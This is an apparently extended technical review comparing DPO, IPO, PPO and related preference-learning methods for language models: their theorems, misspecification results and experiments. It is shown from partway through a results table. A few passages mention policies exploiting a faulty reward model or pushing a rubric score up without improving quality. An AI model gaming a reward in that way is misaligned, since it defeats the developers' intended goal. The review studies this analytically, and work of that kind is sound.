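| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Switching to the current policy raised the win rate by about 5 points on both datasets. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 points on the other, though the smaller gain was within the noise.

### Samplers that change the result

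If Bradley-Terry holds and the data link all responses, the choice of sampler doesn't change the policy that DPO reaches with unlimited data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies other cases, mainly IPO, whose win-rate reward depends on the sampler even when Bradley-Terry holds.

For example, if the three responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, IPO with β = 0.1 and uniform sampling multiplies the odds of C against A by 7.7. If the sampler produces only A and C, the factor is 10.1. Comparisons with B do less to separate A and C, because both usually beat B. Chen and colleagues prove that, for many preferences with a consistent order, sampling better responses more often concentrates the policy more on the best ones.

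In an online loop, this effect can reinforce itself. Chen and colleagues describe the loop with two parameters, λ and a. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The reference model in each round is proportional to π^a·π_ref^(1−a), so a = 0 keeps the original reference model and a = 1 replaces it with the current policy.

Preferences that form a cycle can make the policy oscillate forever. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + m, and both the original reference model and the fixed source are uniform. The balanced policy, which gives each response a third of the time, is unstable if

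a² + m²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

This happens when β is below 0.096 if win rates are two thirds, all samples are fresh and the reference model is the original one. If half the samples come from the fixed source, the threshold falls to 0.048. With a = 1, the policy oscillates for every β as long as some samples are fresh. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences. In this example, with only fresh samples, it requires β above 0.144.

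If the preferences have a sufficiently consistent order, the policy can collapse onto one response. When a = 1, it eventually gives the top response every time. A smaller a preserves some variety, but less as λ/(β(1 − a)) grows. Chen and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

The researchers simulated the IPO loop on preferences among four responses, derived from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Larger values of a and λ/β led to stronger oscillations in 118 cyclic cases and more concentrated policies in 4,924 ordered ones. But the cycles arose because they chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are in real comparisons. The researchers also used exact preference probabilities and didn't train a language model.

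Kim and colleagues found a related problem with REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in a reward model's scores and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If every round is solved exactly, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the example with rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and β = 1, five rounds would raise C's share from 47% to 98%. In their chat experiment, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A modified version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

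## When do DPO and PPO reach the same policy?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as a shorter route to the policy that two-stage RLHF aims for. Later theorems establish when the two routes end at the same place, but they idealize PPO. They assume a procedure that takes the fitted reward r̂ and finds, among all the policies the network can express, the one that exactly maximizes

E[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

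In practice, PPO can fall short of this maximum. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, PPO did worse than DPO even with access to the true reward. A policy that exactly maximized the objective could not have done worse, so PPO must not have reached the maximum. The theorems compare the optimal policies for the two methods and don't account for errors in reaching them.

### When the reward and policy classes match

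The reward class is the set of reward functions the reward model can express, and the policy class is the set of policies the language model can express. Every policy has an implicit reward, so the policy class also defines a set of implicit rewards. If this set equals the reward class, DPO and PPO reach the same policy.

DPO and reward-model training minimize the same logistic loss. When they search the same set of functions, they find the same minimizer, so the fitted reward is r̂ = β log(π_DPO/π_ref). Substituting this into the second-stage objective gives

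E_π[β log(π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β·KL(π ‖ π_DPO).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, zero, only at π = π_DPO. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO had already found.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved the first results of this kind. One theorem leaves out the reference model, so a response's score is its log-probability under the policy. The second stage of training then maximizes reward plus entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. If the class of reward models matches the class of policies and the optimization is exact, two-stage training gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

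Their other theorem restores the reference model, with β = 1. The reward class still consists of log-probabilities, log π(y|x), whereas DPO's implicit rewards are log-ratios. If π_mle is the policy that best fits the comparisons without a reference model, the fitted reward is log π_mle, and the target policy for both methods is proportional to π_ref·π_mle. A network that can express π_ref and π_mle may not be able to express their product, so the theorem also assumes that the policy class contains it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by matching the reward class to the log-ratios, as in the proof above.

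The equivalence holds for a dataset of any size and coverage, because scarce data cause the same errors in both methods. This doesn't contradict the theorem that DPO needs more coverage than two-stage RLHF. That theorem bounds the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so the two methods fit different classes of reward functions.

In practice, developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer, but the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can still belong to different function classes. The reward model computes one number from the whole response. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for single tokens, and the policy's probabilities over possible next tokens must sum to 1 at every position.

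Swamy and colleagues tested this near-match on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons, and DPO was the optimizer throughout. In the online version, the reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the online model's summaries better than those from ordinary DPO, even though the online version used no new human labels. At least one condition of the theorems must therefore fail in practice, and Swamy and colleagues suspect that reward functions are easier to learn than policies.

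### DPO has every PPO solution, and perhaps more

When several rewards fit the data equally well, matching classes guarantee only that both methods have the same set of solutions. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared these sets without restricting either class. They proved that the policies idealized PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

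If a reward r minimizes the reward-model loss, its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss. The policy's implicit reward differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so it has the same loss as r. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because every implicit reward is also a reward function that the reward model could represent. Policies that exploit a faulty reward model therefore remain among the minimizers of the DPO loss.

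For the second half, Xu and colleagues use three responses and a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second.

| Response | π_ref | A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | PPO's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preferred) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 (rejected) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (absent from the data) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

As in Fisch and colleagues' result, the DPO loss is at its minimum once the rejected response has zero probability and the preferred one has some, so the rest can go to the third response. PPO can't give the third response any probability, because its policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a finite factor, exp(r̂/β), and the reference model gives that response zero probability.

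Song and colleagues object that the example assumes a noiseless preference, which under Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward, and that it allows the learned reward to be arbitrarily wrong. Their counterexample drops both assumptions and still shows that DPO can't guarantee good performance when coverage is poor.

Both constructions still need a response that the reference model never gives. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the third response 0.2% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, with β = 0.1. A reward model that scores the third response 0.77 points above the first fits the single comparison as well as any other reward model. Exact PPO would then give the third response 90% of the time. More generally, if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, any DPO solution with finite implicit rewards is the optimal policy for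 those rewards, so PPO can reach it too. Language models rarely if ever assign a probability of exactly zero, so the difference between the two sets of solutions nearly disappears. The solution that training tends to reach matters more than this difference.

In a simulation, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often, and PPO found the best response to every prompt.

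### Well-tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on language models, using Llama 2 with seven billion parameters for dialogue and Code Llama with 34 billion for the programming tests in the table. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model or a program's test cases label them, and the latest policy becomes the new reference model.

| Test and measure | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
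|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to an earlier model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in 5 attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with 10 submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

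PPO's margin over DPO was smallest in ordinary dialogue. In GPT-4's direct comparisons of responses on HH-RLHF, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The margin was largest on CodeContests. After one pass of DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems.

DPO's results on SafeRLHF depended heavily on how well the starting model matched the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, DPO produced a model that gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the Alpaca model without any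 of these changes.

These experiments show that PPO can beat DPO by a wide margin, but they don't test the theorem. In the programming experiments, PPO learned from whether its own new programs passed real test cases, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Iterative DPO had the same kind of feedback and still did worse than the starting model, so fresh and accurate labels alone don't explain PPO's lead.

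PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64, standard PPO cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A moving reference model changes the objective, so the best PPO runs no longer optimized the fixed-reference objective from which DPO is derived. Even then, PPO did not always help. The seven-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of these problems after PPO, compared with 30.0% before.

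### When the network cannot express the ideal policy

Gopalan and colleagues study what happens when the true reward is not among the implicit rewards that the network can express. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly and an optimizer that finds the exact minimum. DPO then chooses the policy π that minimizes

Σ n(y,y')·KL(p*(y,y') ‖ p_π(y,y')),

where n(y,y') is the number of times people compared y with y', p* is the true preference probability, and p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible ones. If the true reward lies in that set, the sum can reach zero, and the counts make no difference as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Otherwise the policy must predict some pairs wrongly, and the counts determine which ones.

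Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3. Raising θ moves probability from the second response to the first, and lowering θ does the reverse.

The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. No θ reproduces all three true reward differences, because the implicit reward of response 3 is always midway between the other two. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair, whose true difference is 1, by setting βθ close to 1. With β = 10, this gives θ ≈ 0.1.

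Two-stage RLHF doesn't have this problem if its reward model can give each of the three responses any score. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the differences between the rewards 1, 2 and 0, however unevenly people compared the responses. The second stage then chooses θ to maximize the expected reward minus the KL penalty, which gives θ ≈ −0.05.

| Policy, with β = 10 | Response 1 (reward 1) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 0) | Expected reward |
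|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 1.02 |
| Best policy of any form | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 1.07 |

DPO has made the best response less likely and lowered the expected reward. More comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Better coverage would not help either, because the reference model is already uniform.

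Other proportions give very different policies. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, DPO sets 2βθ = −1, so θ = −0.05, as in RLHF. If nearly all are between 2 and 3, DPO arrives at θ = −0.2. The expected reward then rises to 1.07, but the KL penalty grows to 0.13, so the objective is still lower than for the reference model. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ is about −0.04, close to the right answer. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether their proportions are good, because that depends on what the network can express.

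With an accurate reward, exact RLHF never lowers the expected reward below the reference model's. The reference model is always one of the available policies, and its KL penalty is zero, so the chosen policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty must be at least the reference model's expected reward. Because the penalty is never negative, the chosen policy's expected reward must be at least that high too.

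For large β, Gopalan and colleagues also derive how far RLHF moves the weights. The change is approximately

(1/β)·F⁻¹·g,

where g is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference model, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in its weights. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a natural gradient step. In the example g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so the change is −0.5/β, or −0.05 for β = 10. Both g and F are averages over the reference model's responses. The comparison counts don't enter.

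A policy with one weight is severely restricted. Real networks have billions of weights, though still fewer than the number of possible responses, and nobody has measured how often this kind of reversal occurs in these networks.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use the same formula to repair DPO. Two rewards lead RLHF to the same policy, for large β, if they have the same gradient g. This means that their difference δ must satisfy

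E_ref[δ(x,y)·∇ log π_ref(y|x)] = 0.

AuxDPO adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response and keeps the logistic loss. This number can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, while a constraint on δ prevents it from absorbing the part that should change the policy. Training adjusts the policy's weights and δ together, and the finished policy doesn't use δ.

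In the example, the gradient of log π_ref is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, so the constraint requires δ to be equal for responses 1 and 2. With β = 10, the true rewards then split into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part on the right is the implicit reward at θ = −0.05, and the rest is δ. This combination predicts every comparison correctly, so the counts no longer affect the result, and the policy is the one RLHF would produce. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the same holds in general, up to an error that becomes negligible as β grows.

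The method is less accurate when β is small. In the paper's simulation of this example, with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.90, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20. These figures are for β = 1, where maximizing the objective exactly would give θ ≈ −1 and an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moved θ in the right direction, but only about half as far as the exact solution.

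The constraint raises a further difficulty for language models. In the theorem, δ has an entry for every possible response, and there are far more possible responses than weights, but a training set usually contains far fewer responses than the network has weights. The gradients of those training responses are then probably linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation instead replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and deliberately keeps δ away from zero, so the method Gopalan and colleagues tested is looser than the one in their theorem.

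It did well nonetheless. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The comparison included DPOP, a version of DPO that penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Part of MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

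In separate tests on two smaller models, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was especially clear when only the last block of the network was trained. This fits the explanation that AuxDPO compensates for limited capacity. But the language-model experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF. AuxDPO also needs much more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

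### Which class is too small?

Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy but give RLHF an accurate reward. Shi and colleagues also consider the reverse, and the case where the policy class and the reward class are both too small. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by J, the policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
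|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the ideal policy | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may do worse |
| Policy class is misspecified | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

One example illustrates all four cases. It uses the same one-weight family of policies, but with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2. A restricted policy must belong to this family. A restricted reward model must give response 3 a reward midway between those of the other two. All pairs are equally common.

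| Reward model | Policy | J for two-stage RLHF | J for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The ideal policy gives responses 1 and 2 half the time each and almost never gives response 3. The restricted policy can't do this, because raising the probability of one good response lowers that of the other. Its best option is to strongly favour one of them, with θ at 2 or −2, and RLHF finds this solution. DPO stays at θ = 0, because comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push θ up as much as comparisons of 2 and 3 push it down. These comparisons also cancel out when the restricted reward model is trained, so it gives all three responses the same score, and RLHF using that reward model stays at the reference model.

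Fresh comparisons don't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also stays at θ = 0 in the second row of the table, even with the PILAF sampler. Feng and colleagues designed that sampler to make the DPO gradient follow the gradient of J, but it does so only up to a second-order error, which can be large when rewards differ as much as they do here.

In another example, online DPO does improve the result. The rewards are now 24, 12 and 0, and the policy and the reward model are restricted in the same way. Offline DPO and RLHF stop at θ ≈ 0.76, with J = 15.6, because the many comparisons in which response 2 beats response 3 keep θ low. Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy, so as θ rises, response 2 becomes rarer and so do these comparisons. Online DPO therefore reaches θ = 2, with J = 20.3.

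With an unrestricted reward model, RLHF would reach θ = 2 in this example as well, and online DPO would match it. Online DPO therefore closes the gap in some problems where only the policy is too small, but not in all of them.

If both classes are too small and one contains the other, Shi and colleagues construct some examples in which RLHF wins and others in which DPO wins. The differences vary greatly in size. In one example, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse, but only by about 0.000005 in J. In another, three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reward model can express only one function, which ranks response 1 first but wrongly places response 3 above response 2. RLHF still scores 0.73 and DPO 0.67, because favouring response 1 happens to make response 3 less likely.

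Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward function, learned or implicit, produces the better policy. "Better" can't mean a closer fit to the comparisons, because in the last example DPO's implicit reward fitted them more closely and still led to a worse policy.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas the ideal policy has to choose each token in light of every continuation the reference model might produce. InstructGPT used a reward model of six billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion, which suggests that reward models can be small. Shi and colleagues also prove that, when the true reward depends on only a few features, learning a separate reward model can take fewer comparisons than DPO.

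### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tried to reproduce the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. For an accurate reward model, they gave RLHF this same scorer. For a weak one, they trained only the last block and the output layer of a GPT-2 network on a fixed preference dataset. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. They ran each experiment three times.

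RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weak and the reward was accurate. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were weak to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When neither was weak, the result depended on the scale of the rewards. They multiplied the scores by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased. This agrees with their analysis of the second-order error in online DPO, which grows with the rewards.

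These experiments used online DPO, trained on new responses with exact preference probabilities from the true reward. The weak reward model had no such information about the policy's new responses, so DPO's lead in that case may reflect better labels as well as the reward model's limited capacity.

The experiments didn't use PPO either. For stability, Shi and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and minimized the squared difference between each pair's reward gap, true or learned, and its implicit reward gap. At each step, the gradient of this loss is proportional to that of −J, with the reward model's score replacing the true reward when a reward model is used. This method therefore optimizes the same objective as PPO does in the theorems, but without a critic or clipping. The results support the theory's account of the two objectives at a small scale, but they don't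 show how closely PPO itself would have followed it.

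## Why does a separate reward model often do better on the same data?

Training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it often works better than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, even when both methods use the same data. This is puzzling because a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons and the language model it started from. New responses from the policy add none either, if the reward model labels them. Under the data processing inequality from information theory, processing a dataset can lose information about its source but can't create any. By this argument, direct fitting should work at least as well.

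The inequality limits only what an ideal learner could extract from the data. A real learner may extract less, so the question is what information a separate reward model uses that DPO misses.

### The gap in a controlled experiment

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts shows how large the gap can be. They trained a reward model only on the comparisons used for offline DPO, which covered about 93,000 posts. They then used it to rank new summaries for online DPO. Every DPO run used the same settings. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

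| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the same number of training steps, online DPO leads by about 6 points at both model sizes after one pass, and by 7 points for the smaller model after two passes. With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so these gaps are probably real. However, these results are for online DPO with a reward model, not PPO.

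GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to be the cause. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies by their fit to the human comparisons plus a KL penalty, and a round of online training still improved on offline DPO.

### Samples, coverage, optimization and data

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations. One is Tang and colleagues' conclusion that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. But these samples contain no new human judgements, and in principle one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses. The benefit therefore can't be new information, though samples may still help a real optimizer find a policy it would otherwise miss.

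Poor coverage could also explain the gap, because offline DPO can't control how far the policy moves from the reference model on responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues think this contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause. HyPO, which adds the missing KL penalty, still performed worse than fully online methods. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. The offline and online runs in the table also used the same regularizer. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the same loss constrains a policy more effectively when the pairs come from the reference model, as they did in the online runs.

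Online training might also be an easier optimization problem. Both kinds of run minimize the same loss, so redundant samples would have to make that loss easier to minimize. Extra filled-in squares do this for a Sudoku, making it easier without changing its solution. The researchers tested this explanation by generating and labelling summaries for nearly three times as many posts. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More redundant samples don't seem to help, although the first batch may already have provided all the benefit such samples can offer.

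Reward models may make better use of varied data. The original comparisons involve summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the supervised model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the annotator. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, online DPO from the supervised model 58.8%, and an online round on top of offline DPO 65.2%. They take the last figure as evidence that the gap remains. However, they don't report a second offline pass on this dataset as a control, and the gap after a single pass fell from 6.4 points on the original data to 2.0. They expected the smaller gap because the online run mostly relabels the same kind of summaries with a learned judge instead of GPT-4o. It also fits the coverage explanation, since the offline pairs now come from the starting policy.

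The evidence supports a fifth explanation, that reward models generalize better. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scoring model on the same comparisons and measured the likelihood each gave to held-out human choices, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Log-probability of the response under a policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
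| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't explain why models with the same starting point and data should differ even on familiar kinds of comparison. The training settings may explain part of the difference. The reward model's learning rate was ten times that used for the other two scores, and its batches were half as large. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate because it gave the best DPO policies, but it may not have given the best implicit rewards.

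### Is checking a response easier than writing one?

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap, which exists when checking a response is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model can learn what makes a good route just from some comparisons in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats another route. To learn to walk the maze, it has to learn the best direction at every square.

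Language models face a similar problem because they write one token at a time. The best policy chooses each token with a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(q/β), where q is the token's value. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token,

q = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response.

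Suppose β = 1 and a response has two tokens. The reward is 2 if the second token is "good" and 0 otherwise. The reference model continues with "good" 50% of the time after a first token A, and 10% of the time after B. The value of A is then log(0.5·e² + 0.5) = 1.43, and the value of B is log(0.1·e² + 0.9) = 0.49. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 2.6, although the reward does not depend on the first token. A reward model only has to learn that "good" is worth 2 points. The policy then learns how much to favor A from the responses generated in the second stage, whereas DPO has to learn this from comparisons.

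Swamy and colleagues argue that training a reward model first can in effect narrow the search, even though the equivalence theorem gives both methods the same set of functions to search. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they can express complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the first stage in effect searches only simple rewards, and the second stage returns only policies that are optimal for them. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training then gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly while searching only these policies, provided that optimization is exact and the network can express all of them. Ordinary DPO searches all policies, so it should need more data. They know of no practical way to restrict the search to these policies except by training a reward model first.

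Their experiments offer some support. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy generated several summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best one almost as well as a reward model the size of the policy. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no clear gain. A small network is apparently enough to judge summaries, although noisy labels or limited data could also explain why larger reward models did little better.

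Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks on which checking should be about as hard as writing. In the first, the model had to summarize each post in two words, which leaves little to plan ahead. An online round raised the win rate of offline DPO from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden human-written one. Judging a summary then requires knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

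Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. For example, coverage is a smaller problem for short responses. A reward model can hardly learn to predict overlap with a text it never sees, so online training against it would help little under almost any explanation.

The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That is possible, but we would also expect a constant gap if its cause were unrelated to sample size. Their gap is also larger than the 6-point gap in the table, so the true size of the advantage is uncertain.

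The ease of checking seems to depend on the model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-32B to judge answers improved its judgements by 10%, but that Qwen3-1.7B barely improved at judging its own answers and the resulting judge didn't improve the policy.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that in fiction writing, the best of several stories usually beat a single one, and that the gain was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion-parameter one. But training against a fixed scoring rubric pushed the reward close to its maximum without consistently improving the stories. A checker therefore helps only while the policy isn't exploiting its mistakes. Neither paper compares a reward model with DPO on the same preference data.

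### Reward features and policy features

If policies are harder to learn than rewards, DPO should need more comparisons. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for a simple case. The reward is linear in d_R known features, the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features before normalization, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Ignoring logarithms and coverage, n comparisons leave an error of order

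√(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Both methods also lose an amount of reward proportional to β by staying near the reference model, because Nika and colleagues measure reward without the KL penalty.

DPO's error contains a factor of 1/β because a policy's weights correspond to reward weights divided by β. The squared error in the policy's weights is therefore about d_P/(β²n). The KL divergence from the best policy is roughly the same, and the penalized objective falls below its maximum by β times that divergence, or about d_P/(βn).

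A very small β therefore hurts DPO, while a large one keeps its policy too close to the reference model. The best β is of order √(d_P/n), and DPO's error is then of the same order. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the error is about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constant factors. DPO would need 100 million comparisons to reach 0.01.

The bounds are less informative when the reward and the policy have the same number of features. Nika and colleagues suggest that RLHF then does better on small datasets and DPO on very large ones. But if the reward and the policy use the same features, the reward and policy classes match, and the equivalence theorem implies that both methods return the same policy, so the difference between the bounds must come from the analysis. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in the number of comparisons needed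 in this case.

### A sparse reward that becomes dense

Nika and colleagues' bounds don't explain why a policy should need more features than a reward. In the paper that contains their misspecification table, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the numbers of features are equal but the policy is still harder to learn. A response consists of two tokens, a and b, and its reward is

r(a,b) = β·(w·φ(a) + φ₁(a,b)).

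Here φ(a) is a list of d features, and φ₁(a,b) is a single feature of the pair. Only k of the d weights in w are nonzero, so the reward is sparse. Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token and have to learn only those for the first.

The reward model has to learn the reward weights w, while DPO has to learn policy weights that reproduce w·φ(a) plus the value of the continuations b after a, which is log E_ref[exp(φ₁(a,b))]. In Shi and colleagues' construction, this extra term depends on all d features, so the policy weights are dense even though w is sparse.

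They prove that the average squared error in reward differences is at most of order (k log d)/n for a suitable reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. The reward model has to estimate only k weights, and the factor log d comes from having to find out which ones.

The advantage is modest for realistic values of d and k. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights on its last layer of features. With d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B, k lies between 172 and 307, and the ratio d/(k·log d) is 2.9 at the lower value of k and 1.6 at the higher. The bounds leave out constant factors, which could easily be larger than this ratio.

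DPO's lower bound also applies only when n is at least of order d², which here is about 17 million comparisons, or about 180 times the size of the Reddit dataset.

The reward model's guarantee requires an estimator that limits the number of nonzero weights. Trying every set of 172 weights out of 4,096 would take more than 10^300 fits. A faster estimator penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its guarantee is only of order √(k·log d/n). With 17 million comparisons, that is about 0.009, while d/n is about 0.0002. The theorem therefore proves no advantage for the faster estimator in the range where DPO's lower bound holds, and ordinary reward models use neither estimator.

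Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that, with ordinary training and few comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either safety or overall quality. They did not look for sparse weights with either method, so the result supports the theorem's particular mechanism less than it supports the broader claim that rewards are easier to learn.

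### Scores tied to particular tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They argue that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response, and less on its meaning, than a separate reward model's scores do.

Suppose each response is a single token, people prefer "good" to "bad", and training changes only the network's last layer. A separate reward model applies one list of weights to the representation of the prompt and response together, so if "great" has a representation similar to that of "good", its score rises too. The implicit reward depends on a separate output vector for each token. Training on the comparison changes only the vectors for "good" and "bad", so "great" and "awful" keep equal implicit rewards. In a real network the representations also change, which weakens the effect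 but doesn't necessarily remove it.

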